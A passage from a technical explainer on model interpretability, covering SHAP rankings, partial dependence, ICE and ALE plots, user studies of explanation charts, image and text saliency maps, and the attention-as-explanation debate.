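Suppose an input contributes 0.40, or 40 percentage points, in 2% of cases and nothing in the rest. Its average contribution is 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008. An input that moves every prediction by only 0.02 ranks above it, with a bar two and a half times as long. Yet among 10,000 applicants, the lower-ranked input could determine the outcome for 200 people. A beeswarm plot would show those 200 as a thin tail far to the right, but the input might not get a row. By default, the plot shows only the ten inputs with the highest averages, though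 the software can sort by the largest single contribution instead.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, in *Summarize with Caution*, tried several alternatives to the average. They began by interviewing ten developers about how they explain models. All ten used the averaged ranking somewhere in their work, and some complained that it undervalues inputs that are rare but influential. The researchers then took two models, one that predicts income from American census data and one that predicts the risk of death from a health survey, and ranked the inputs of each by four statistics:

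- the average absolute contribution;
- the range, from the lowest contribution to the highest;
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th;
- the share of cases in which the input is among the three largest contributors.

In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by average influence but second by range, because a few people had extremely large losses. Capital gain ranked third by average influence but was among the top three contributors for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week was among the top three for 34%, despite a much lower average (0.43 against 0.73 for capital gain). In the health model, the red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also had a large typical range. The red cell count probably had a large influence on the predictions for a few patients and little influence on the rest.

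No single statistic replaces the average. The typical range ignores the top 5% of cases, so it would give a score of zero to the input worth 0.40 in 2% of cases. The full range would catch that input, but it would also raise the rank of any input with one mistyped number. Even among the four loan applicants, income ranks above debts by average (4 points to 3.5) but below debts by range (8 points to 10).

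Seven of the ten developers returned to try the four rankings. Each first saw a notebook with the usual ranking, a beeswarm and a scatter plot for each input, then a second notebook that added the other three rankings. Most described the model in terms of three to five top inputs after seeing the first notebook, but they became less sure that they understood it after seeing the second. Five of the seven started looking for faults where the rankings disagreed. One traced the high average of capital gain to outliers, and another noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which must be a data error.

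The beeswarm in the first notebook already contained the information behind the new rankings, so the extra bar charts seem to have made people notice it. The sample was tiny, everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, and most participants followed suggestions printed beside each statistic. Several doubted they would have time to compare four rankings in their jobs. A quicker method is to sort the inputs once by average and once by range, then investigate only those whose rank changes.

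### Effect curves

Plotting an input's contribution for many people shows how its effect changes with its value, which a chart of one person can't show. In the documentation for SHAP's waterfall plot, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers one person's predicted chance of a high income, which seems backwards. A plot of many people shows that small gains lower the predicted chance more than no gain at all, though explaining why would take further work on the data.

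An effect curve approaches this directly, by changing the input and watching the output. The oldest kind in common use is the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. The analyst picks an input and a series of values for it. At each value, the software overwrites that input in every past case, leaves the other inputs alone, runs the model and averages the outputs. For input $j$ and $n$ cases,

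$$\mathrm{PD}_j(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(x,\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

where $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for the other inputs of case $i$. In the loan example, setting everyone's debts below 40% of income gives the four past applicants risks of 6%, 14%, 6% and 30%, an average of 14%. Setting everyone's debts above 40% gives 14%, 22%, 14% and 46%, an average of 24%. The curve is therefore flat at 14%, jumps by 10 points at the threshold and is flat again at 24%.

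The 10-point rise is an average. Risk rises by 8 points for each of the three applicants who had paid on time and by 16 for applicant D, who had missed a payment. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which shows a separate curve for each case instead of only the average. It takes no extra runs of the model, because the software has already calculated every point to get the average.

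Their main example shows how much an average can conceal. They generated 1,000 cases from the formula

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}[X_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise}$$

with each $X$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. When $X_3$ is negative, $Y$ falls by 5 for each unit of $X_2$. When $X_3$ is zero or more, the extra term reverses this and $Y$ rises by 5. Each condition covers half the cases, so the slopes of −5 and +5 average to zero. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a gradient boosting model, and its partial dependence plot for $X_2$ was nearly flat, as if the input didn't matter. The ICE plot showed two bundles of lines crossing in an X.

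The same can happen with real data. In a model of house prices in Boston neighbourhoods, the average curve for the age of the homes was almost flat. To compare the individual curves, Goldstein and colleagues made a centred ICE plot, in which all the curves start from the same point, and coloured each curve by the number of rooms. Age tended to raise the predicted price in neighbourhoods with larger homes and lower it in those with smaller homes. By the right-hand edge of the plot, the curves had spread apart by up to about 14% of the full range of prices.

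Parallel curves mean that the input has the same effect on everyone, so the average is a fair summary. Curves that cross or spread apart show an interaction in the model, meaning that the input's effect depends on other inputs, but that interaction may not exist in the world. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) found that the predicted risk jumped between two types of chest pain for some heart patients but not for others, and warns that such differences can come from noise or overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its training data.

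ICE plots also become unreadable with thousands of cases. *SpICE* (2023) criticises one software package for drawing only ten curves however large the data set, and suggests drawing semi-transparent curves for a sample chosen to represent different kinds of case.

### Inputs that move together

Overwriting a column, like shuffling one, can create cases that don't exist. Molnar's *8.2 Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a model that values houses by living area and number of rooms. To find the partial dependence at 30 square metres, the software sets every house to that size, including those with ten rooms. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey for insurers, uses the example of people who weigh 10 kg and are 1.80 metres tall.

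In the small creditworthiness model where income and savings always match, the partial dependence curve for income goes from 45 to 75, although real applicants score either 40 or 90. This happens because the averages include the same imaginary applicants as interventional SHAP. A curve for a single case has the same defect. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each curve at the case's real value, which at least shows the reader how far the rest of the curve is from that value.

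As with shuffling, the harm is greatest in flexible models. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) illustrates this with 200 points scattered closely around a diagonal line. To calculate partial dependence at 0.3, the software needs the model's output along the whole vertical line through 0.3, but most of that line has no data near it.

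One fix is to average the model's output only over cases whose actual value is close to the one being plotted. This avoids impossible houses but mixes the effects of related inputs. Suppose a model adds £2,000 to a home's predicted price for each square metre and £10,000 for each room. If homes of 30 square metres have one room and homes of 100 square metres have four, the average prediction rises by £170,000 between the two sizes, of which £30,000 is due to the rooms. A chart labelled "living area" would show the whole £170,000 as the effect of area.

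Apley proposed accumulated local effects, or ALE, which average changes in the output instead of the output itself. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the input's range into intervals that each contain about the same number of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, run the model once with the input at the interval's upper edge and once at its lower edge, leave the other inputs alone, and subtract.
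3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero.

In symbols, with $z_k$ for the edges and $N_k$ for the $n_k$ cases in interval $k$,

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in N_k} \Bigl[f\bigl(z_k, x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr) - f\bigl(z_{k-1}, x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)\Bigr] - \text{constant}$$

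The method compares a home of 30 square metres only with itself at nearby sizes, such as 29 and 31. The home has one room in both runs, so the effect of the number of rooms cancels out, and the curve rises by the correct £140,000 between 30 and 100 square metres. The method also needs only 2,000 runs of the model for 1,000 cases, while partial dependence at 20 values needs 20,000.

Each interval in an ALE chart contains different homes, so the line doesn't show how the prediction for one small flat would change if its floor area kept increasing. Many narrow intervals can make the line jagged, while a few wide ones can hide detail. The chart has no curves for individual homes, so opposite effects can cancel out without the reader noticing. If an input has no natural order, such as occupation, the analyst has to invent one before using ALE.

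Molnar recommends accumulated local effects (ALE) over partial dependence as a rule of thumb, since inputs are usually correlated to some extent, and slightly prefers partial dependence when they aren't. It can also be useful to examine strange combinations of inputs deliberately. A bank that expects to lend to a new kind of customer, for example, needs to know how the model behaves for cases missing from the old data.

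### Two inputs at once

A heat map can show the joint effect of two inputs. One runs along the bottom, the other up the side, and colour shows the output. Partial dependence maps and ALE maps look alike, but a partial dependence map shows the total effect, while an ALE map usually shows only the interaction, which is what remains after subtracting the average and each input's separate effect. The table gives both quantities for debts and missed payments in the loan model, assuming that half of applicants have low incomes and that all four combinations are equally common.

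| Applicant | Total effect (estimated risk) | Interaction only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% | +2 |
| High debts only | 18% | −2 |
| Missed payment only | 26% | −2 |
| Both | 42% | +2 |

The total map directly shows the risk for an applicant with both problems, which is 42%. To get that figure from the interaction map, a reader would also need the overall average and the separate curve for each input. The interaction map is better for finding out whether the effect of one input depends on the other, because it is blank when it doesn't. A total map can show a complex colour pattern even when the model just adds two separate effects. If an interaction map lacks a clear title, readers may wrongly conclude that applicants with neither problem are as risky as applicants with both. When the two inputs are correlated, many cells of an ALE map contain no cases, and the designer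 should grey them out.

### Bars against waterfalls and force plots

Collaris and colleagues tested whether the more elaborate charts of single decisions help readers. They trained a gradient boosting model to predict Boston house prices from 12 inputs and recruited 267 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person saw two of the three chart types, each for a different house, and answered nine questions about each chart. Two questions were about which inputs mattered most, four about whether inputs raised or lowered the price, and three about adding contributions together. The percentages below are a typical participant's chances of answering correctly, calculated from the coefficients of the statistical model that the researchers fitted to the answers.

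| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs matter most | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction of the effect | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Adding contributions | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The differences between bar charts and waterfalls were too small to distinguish from chance, even on addition, which the waterfall's staggered bars are meant to show. People did worse with force plots on importance and addition, but not on direction. They also took longer on the importance questions and rated the force plot as less informative. This disadvantage appeared mostly on the first house. People who saw the force plot second, after a bar chart or a waterfall, did about as well as everyone else.

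The researchers suspected that SHAP's design choices were to blame, so they ran the experiment again with 279 new people. This time the waterfall read from top to bottom and the force plot put positive contributions on the right. Overall scores hardly changed. The force plot's disadvantage looked smaller, but the evidence for that was weak. Their conclusion that the force plot was "consistently worse" is a little strong because it rests mainly on the first experiment. They point out that the force plot's bars run along one line while the other charts stack theirs, so the layout may matter more than the idea of opposing forces. Visual skills and knowledge of AI made little difference to which chart worked best.

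People did badly on one question with every chart. When asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain input increased, 91% answered that it would rise or fall. The correct answer was that they couldn't tell, for reasons formalized in the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. The researchers suspect that people relied on common sense, such as the idea that more crime must lower prices. Rearranging the bars would not have helped, because answering a "what if?" question requires an effect curve or a new run of the model.

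On this evidence, a plain bar chart with the base value and final output printed beside it is a sensible default for explaining a single decision. A waterfall chart is a reasonable alternative when readers need to see how the contributions add up to the output.

### Understanding a biased model

A chart that people understand well doesn't necessarily make them trust the model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a plainly unfair loan model. The model used age, education, occupation, weekly hours and sex, and in a test it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. The study had 818 participants, mostly people with little knowledge of machine learning, and 438 of them took part in a comparison of six displays. Each of these people saw one type of display for seven decisions, including those for a man and a woman who differed only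 in sex but received different answers.

The displays included a SHAP waterfall, a SHAP force plot and LIME's bar chart, which comes with a table of inputs and a bar for the final probability. ELI5 is a coloured table of contributions. Ceteris-paribus profiles show the effect of each input as a separate curve. Anchors are rules that list conditions under which the model almost always gives the same answer. The researchers used the same contributions and the same order of inputs across the displays wherever they could, so the scores reflect the designs more than the methods of calculation.

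| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a modest correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias accounted for nearly all of this. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, so the loss of trust through perceived bias was about 0.63 points per point of comprehension. Comprehension had no detectable effect of its own once the analysis controlled for perceived bias.

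The effect curves may have scored low on comprehension partly because of the questions, which asked whether the model would approve the loan, which input had the most predictive power and which inputs pushed towards yes or no. Effect curves don't show each input's contribution, so readers had to infer the answers from how much each line moved. Questions about what would happen if an applicant worked longer hours would have favoured the curves.

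Correlations can't show the direction of influence, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three further experiments. In the first, they added printed contributions that appeared when the reader pointed at the effect curves. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26. In the second, they replaced the model with one that approved men and women, and older and younger people, at nearly equal rates. Its accuracy fell only from 81.4% to 79.0%. Perceived bias fell by 0.33 standard deviations and trust rose by 0.44, so people responded to whether the model was actually fair.

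In the third experiment, the researchers kept the unfair model and compared two versions of one display, a busier one with extra effect curves and a simpler one without axes. The busier version lowered perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations and raised trust by 0.20, while comprehension barely changed. This result is the most troubling for anyone who relies on such charts, because a lender could make an unfair model look more trustworthy just by cluttering the screen.

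These experiments show that a display's design changes trust, but they don't fully establish that comprehension is the cause. Printing a contribution next to "sex" helps people answer the questions, but it also shows them the bias directly. Sex is also a familiar source of discrimination, and some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. Participants might not have noticed a bias hidden in postcodes, whichever of the six displays they saw. Their own interests also affected trust more than any design did. Trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when participants expected the model to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them.

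The force plot came within a point of the waterfall for comprehension here, but it did worse in the first experiment by Collaris and colleagues. The questions probably explain much of the difference. About two thirds of the LIME group's comprehension score came from questions about direction, where Collaris and colleagues also found no disadvantage for force plots. The loan model also had five inputs rather than twelve, which left more room for labels on a single line. Its participants had a tutorial and read seven force plots in a row. The house-price participants read only one, and the force plot's disadvantage faded among those who had already seen another chart. Neither team varied these conditions separately, so this explanation is a guess that fits both sets of results. If it is right, a force plot is acceptable for trained staff who see a few inputs many times a day, but a bad choice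 for a customer who will see only one.

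## Heat maps over images and text

The loan and house-price charts had between three and twelve inputs. A small photograph, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, has 50,176 pixels, each with separate values for red, green and blue. Methods for images therefore have to score thousands of inputs at once with little computation. Most of these methods also work on text, with some changes.

### Covering part of the input

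The most direct method is to hide part of a picture and see how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and the model's answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, one of the network's internal features responded most strongly to lettering, but covering the wheel affected the output most. A strong response inside a network therefore doesn't show that the output depends on it.

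The map comes from moving the square in fixed steps, left to right and top to bottom, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes. For a picture 224 pixels wide, a 16-pixel square moving 8 pixels at a time has 27 positions in each direction, so the map takes 729 runs of the model. A larger square needs fewer runs but gives a blurrier map. A smaller one may cover so little of the object that the output hardly changes wherever the square goes.

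Grey squares are also rare in ordinary photographs, so the probability may drop partly because the model wasn't trained on anything like the altered picture. The imaginary applicants in SHAP raise the same problem. Some researchers fill the square with random pixels instead, but the result looks no more natural.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, replaced the hundreds of runs with a single backward pass, which gives the slope of a label's score for every colour value of every pixel. They ignored the signs and kept the largest slope among each pixel's three colours:

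$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ijc}}\right|$$

Here $S$ is the score for the label and $x_{ijc}$ is the value of colour $c$ in row $i$ and column $j$. The brightest pixels are those where a tiny change would alter the score most. These maps helped locate objects. In a contest that allowed five guesses per picture, the method had an error rate of 46.4%, although its training data did not include object locations. The winner, which trained on locations, had an error rate of 29.9%.

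Gradient maps usually look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest that this is because slopes fluctuate over tiny distances. When they changed a picture by too little for a person to notice, the slopes for a single pixel changed substantially. To reduce the speckling, they make about 50 copies of the picture, add random noise to each, calculate a map for each copy and average the maps. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well. They concede that the speckles could accurately show scattered pixels that matter, so a cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate.

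Slopes have a more basic problem, which came up with the refused woman's debts: an input can matter a great deal and still have a slope of zero. In image models this often happens once the model is nearly certain of its answer. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with it. The method starts from a reference picture called the baseline, often entirely black, and gradually fades in the real picture, calculating slopes along the way. The attribution for input $i$ is

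$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the model's output, $x$ is the real picture, $x'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all picture).

A model with one input might return the input itself up to 1, and return 1 for anything larger. At an input of 2, the slope is zero, so a gradient map would be blank. Along the path from a baseline of 0 to the input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages to 0.5. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole difference in output between the baseline and the input.

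Like SHAP values, integrated gradients are complete, so developers can check them by adding up the attributions. The software approximates the integral by summing slopes at separate points, and if the attributions don't add up to the difference in output, the approximation needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of that difference.

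The choice of baseline can hide important pixels. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so the attribution is zero however much the pixel matters. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this with a killer whale, whose black parts remain unmarked. The same problem could affect chest X-rays, where air looks dark. A collapsed lung can leave a dark area that a map with a black baseline would barely colour.

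Other baselines have different weaknesses. Using a blurred copy of the picture assigns little importance to pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise will match some pixels by chance, though averaging over many random baselines mostly fixes this. Whoever publishes the map should name the baseline, for the same reason that they should name the reference data for a SHAP chart.

### Grad-CAM

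Pixel-level heat maps often fail to distinguish between labels. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) found that one popular pixel method produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph containing both animals. The paper's own method highlighted the animal that matched each label.

Grad-CAM uses the inside of a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that processes a picture through a series of layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, and each grid records how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the picture. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges. The last convolutional layer responds to things like parts of objects, and it still keeps track of roughly where they are. The calculation has three steps:

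1. Calculate the slope of the label's score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Average the slopes within each feature map, which gives that map a single weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them all up cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero.

In symbols, with $y$ for the label's score, $A^k_{ij}$ for a cell of feature map $k$ and $Z$ for the number of cells,

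$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

Suppose two feature maps have four cells each. The first contains 3, 0, 1 and 0 and has a weight of 2. The second contains 1, 4, 0 and 0 and has a weight of −1. The weighted totals are 5, −4, 2 and 0. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero, so the finished map is 5, 0, 2 and 0. The second cell counted strongly against the label, but it now looks the same as the fourth, which had no effect. The researchers drop the negative values because they probably belong to other objects, and they found that keeping them made the maps worse at locating the labeled object.

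The map is coarse because convolutional networks shrink their grids from layer to layer. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last grid is 14 by 14, so the map consists of 196 numbers. The software stretches them over 50,176 pixels, usually by blending neighbouring values, and the resulting smooth blobs can look more precise than they are. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) points out that each cell of such a grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, which is too coarse to show the edges of individual fingers. If the software first shrank an X-ray from 2,240 pixels across to 224, each cell would cover 160 by 160 pixels of the original, and a small nodule could fit inside one cell.

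An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that it separates labels less well. They also multiplied the Grad-CAM map by a detailed pixel map, which brought out a tiger cat's stripes. Newer image models are often transformers, which cut a picture into patches and lack these convolutional feature maps. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) ranked Grad-CAM second on most of its new measures for convolutional networks, but ranked an adapted version last of five methods for transformers.

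### From numbers to colours

The same attributions can produce very different pictures, depending on how the software colours them. Captum, a free library from Meta, first adds up the attributions for each pixel's three colour channels. If red has +0.3, green has −0.3 and blue has 0, the pixel gets 0. Simonyan and colleagues used a rule that keeps the largest absolute value, which would give the same pixel 0.3.

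The designer must then decide what to do with negative numbers. Captum ignores the sign by default. This is often sensible for gradients of photographs. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball, which can produce negative gradients when it is dark on a light background and positive ones when it is light on a dark background, although both are evidence of a ball. For integrated gradients, the sign shows whether a pixel raised or lowered the output. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a model that grades diabetic eye disease, the edges of lesions got positive attributions and the insides got negative ones, so a map without signs would have shown each lesion as a single patch of colour.

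No single treatment of negative scores works best for every method. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested three on small logic problems. Ignoring the sign worked best for integrated gradients, setting negative scores to zero worked best for Kernel SHAP, and leaving them unchanged worked best for Grad-CAM.

The next step is to clip the largest values, because a few pixels often have values so far above the rest that the remainder of the map would look nearly black. Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile. Captum caps the largest values that together make up 2% of the total. Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* also describes a setting that hides everything below a chosen percentile. Hiding weak values removes clutter but can be misleading, because even random noise would form a few distinct highlights if the weakest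 90% were hidden.

The next step, scaling, can mislead people more than any other. Suppose the largest attribution is 0.8 on one X-ray and 0.008 on another. If the software divides each map by its own maximum, both maps peak at 1 and show the deepest red there.

| | First X-ray | Second X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Largest attribution | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Colour strength, each map on its own scale | 100% | 100% |
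| Colour strength, both maps on the first one's scale | 100% | 1% |

A doctor who saw the two maps side by side might think the model had found equally strong evidence in both. Captum gives each map its own scale and prints a warning only if that scale is below 0.00001, so it would display the second map without a warning. AiTLAS, a library for satellite images, also subtracts the smallest value, so a map whose values run only from 0.50 to 0.52 would still fill the whole colour scale. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a concept such as stripes appears, found that this kind of scaling substantially raised the apparent activation in pictures that didn't contain the concept.

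*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends using one colour scale for a whole set of pictures. When *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) did this for Grad-CAM, the maps faded as the model became less confident, while separately scaled maps did not. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) instead sets a minimum colour range of −0.10 to +0.10, so an attribution of 0.008 would get at most 8% of the full colour.

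A shared scale works only if the numbers mean the same thing in every picture. Integrated gradients are always in units of the model's output, which is a reason to compare them. But Schwenke and Atzmueller found that the method was the best of 14 at ranking inputs within a case and poor when they pooled its scores across cases. Grad-CAM's numbers have no natural unit. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reports that they can fall almost to zero when the model's output is close to 1, because the slopes vanish. On a shared scale, the model's most confident decision could then have the faintest map. Selvaraju and colleagues remove one cause of this by taking slopes of the score before the network converts it into a probability. Printing the model's output next to each map also helps.

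The colours in heat maps have no standard meaning. SHAP uses red for contributions that raise the output, but Captum uses red for negative attributions and green for positive ones. One figure by Selvaraju and colleagues shows evidence in red in its Grad-CAM panels and in blue in its occlusion panels. MONAI, a library for medical images, by default turns the smallest value into 1 and the largest into 0, so a program that paints high numbers red would colour the least important areas red.

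When attributions include both positive and negative values, the middle of the colour scale should represent zero. Julia-XAI's *Getting started* offers a choice between centring the scale on zero and stretching it from the lowest value to the highest. If values run from −0.2 to 0.8, the stretched scale's midpoint is 0.3, so a pixel with no influence gets a colour from the "negative" half.

Finally, the software lays the colours over the picture. Captum's overlay is half transparent and sits on a grey copy of the original, so the same attribution looks darker over a dark area than over a light one. The colour bar, which shows what the colours mean, is off by default. A careful designer would turn it on and show the original picture beside the map, since the overlay can hide details that a doctor needs to check.

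### What a map leaves out

A heat map shows where the influential pixels are, but it doesn't show which of their properties mattered. A red patch on a dog's head could reflect the shape of the ears, the colour of the fur or its texture. To find out, someone has to change one property at a time, for example by recolouring the fur, and run the model again.

The map also can't show how a model combines several parts of an image. Suppose a model's score depends on two patches of an X-ray, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. One model computes $ab$, which is 1 only if both patches are visible. Another computes $a + b - ab$, which is 1 if either patch is visible. When both are visible, the attributions for the patches are as follows:

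| Method | Model that needs both patches | Model that needs either patch |
|---|---|---|
| Covering one patch at a time | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradients | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with both hidden | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Integrated gradients produces the same map for both models. Covering patches and using plain gradients both distinguish the models, but they leave the second model's map blank, as if neither patch mattered. Schwenke and Atzmueller tested 14 methods on problems built from such rules and found that none consistently captured all the relevant inputs. The methods had particular trouble with rules that required exactly one of several inputs to be present. Scores for pairs of inputs preserve more information about these rules, but a picture with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, far too many to draw on it.

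A heat map for one label may also fail to show why the model chose that label over another. Elisha and colleagues distinguish the question "Why a husky?" from "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?", and both from "Why a dog?". Suppose the dog's head adds 3 points to both the husky and shih-tzu scores, while its fur adds 2 to the husky score and takes 1 from the shih-tzu score. A map for "husky" makes the head look most important. Subtracting the shih-tzu map leaves 0 for the head and 3 for the fur, so the fur explains why the model chose husky over shih-tzu. Most software draws only the map for a single label, so designers should print the question it addresses, such as "Why a husky?", above it.

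Even a heat map that marks the right location may not show that the model needed the image. Vision-language models answer written questions about images, and can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone. *AnswerMap* (2026) maps the location such a model has settled on. It compared the peak of each map with a test that removed the whole image. The peak was no better than chance at predicting whether the answer had needed the image, scoring 0.49 where chance is 0.5.

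### Maps of text

Language models break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Integrated gradients produces an attribution for each number, and software usually adds these up to get one score per token. The usual baseline replaces every number with zero. No real word is represented by all zeros, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that this baseline works well because training tends to leave unimportant words with small numbers.

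When a model only sorts texts into categories, one map is enough. Sundararajan and colleagues took a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, and coloured the words in each question. The colours showed that the model reasonably treated "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer, but also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

A model that writes an answer makes a separate prediction for each token, so each token in the answer needs its own map. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this with the translation of "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German. "Morgen" depended mostly on "morning", and "und" mostly on "and". A single map for the sentence would have coloured nearly every English word without showing which German words it influenced. Together, the separate maps form a grid, with the input along one side and the output along the other.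 A prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 200 would need 100,000 cells, plus more to show how earlier parts of the answer influenced later ones.

To get one map for a phrase or a whole answer, software can add up the maps of its tokens. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(\text{answer}) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

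Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer. If each map explains one term of this sum, adding the maps explains the total. This method treats the earlier part of the answer as fixed, so it leaves out a prompt word's effect on the second sentence if the word affected that sentence only by changing the first.

Attributions for input tokens also need merging, because few readers need scores for parts of words. If the model splits "overdrawn" into "over", with +0.3, and "drawn", with −0.1, the sum is +0.2, the average +0.1 and the largest value +0.3. Only the sum ensures that the attributions still add up to the change in output. The choice can also reverse the ranking of documents. A credit report of 1,000 tokens with +0.001 each has a total of 1.0, while a letter of 20 tokens with +0.02 each has a total of 0.4. The report ranks first by total but second by average, so a display should show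 which one it uses.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) draws a new heat map over the image for each step of this reasoning. When the model had to count identical objects, such as red apples, the map often spread across all of them at once instead of moving from one to the next. The map was faint during steps of pure calculation, as expected if the model no longer needs the image.

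### Which passages an answer relied on

People who use a language model to answer questions from documents usually want to know which passages it used. Suppose an employee asks the model to summarise the refused woman's file, and the summary mentions her missed payment. The obvious test is to delete a passage and measure how much the probability of the sentence about the payment falls. But if the credit report and her own letter both mention the payment, deleting only one of them changes nothing, so both score zero.

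*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) solves this by deleting random groups of passages. The software records how probable the original answer remains after each deletion, then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which passages were present. The method resembles LIME, with a penalty that pushes most of the coefficients to zero. In the example, suppose the sentence has a probability of 1 if at least one of the two documents is present and 0 otherwise. Across the four possible combinations, a linear fit without the penalty gives each document a coefficient of 0.5. The method can require only modest computation, because the researchers got useful results from as few as 32 deletion patterns, even when there were many more passages than that.

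Deleting a passage and measuring the change in a statement's probability shows how much the model relied on the passage, which is different from whether the passage supports the statement. If the model already knew the statement from its training, deleting a passage that confirms it has little effect, even though a reader checking the fact would find the passage useful. The test also tracks the probability of one exact wording, which can fall because the model would now express the same fact differently.

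Later work uses deletion to train models. In *SelfCite* (2025), Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues reward a model for citing sentences if its statement becomes less likely when they are removed and stays likely when only they remain. The model learns to produce better citations by itself, so users don't have to wait for dozens of extra runs.

### Attention weights

Language models already calculate numbers that can be displayed as a heat map. For each token, a part of the network called an attention head computes weights for the tokens before it. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each of those tokens. Displaying them takes almost no extra work, which made them popular as explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that information also reaches the output by other routes, so attention weights only partly explain the output.

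Two papers from 2019 turned this into a well-known dispute. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, an older type of language model, and found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. They could also replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping them afterwards doesn't show that a real model could have used the alternatives. They found it harder to produce different weights by training complete models. They also found that equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones on some tasks, so the learned weights could hardly explain much there.

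Jain and Wallace disagreed with Wiegreffe and Pinter partly about whether an explanation has to be the only possible one. Jain and Wallace's deletion results matter more to someone reading a heat map, because that reader wants to know which words affected the output.

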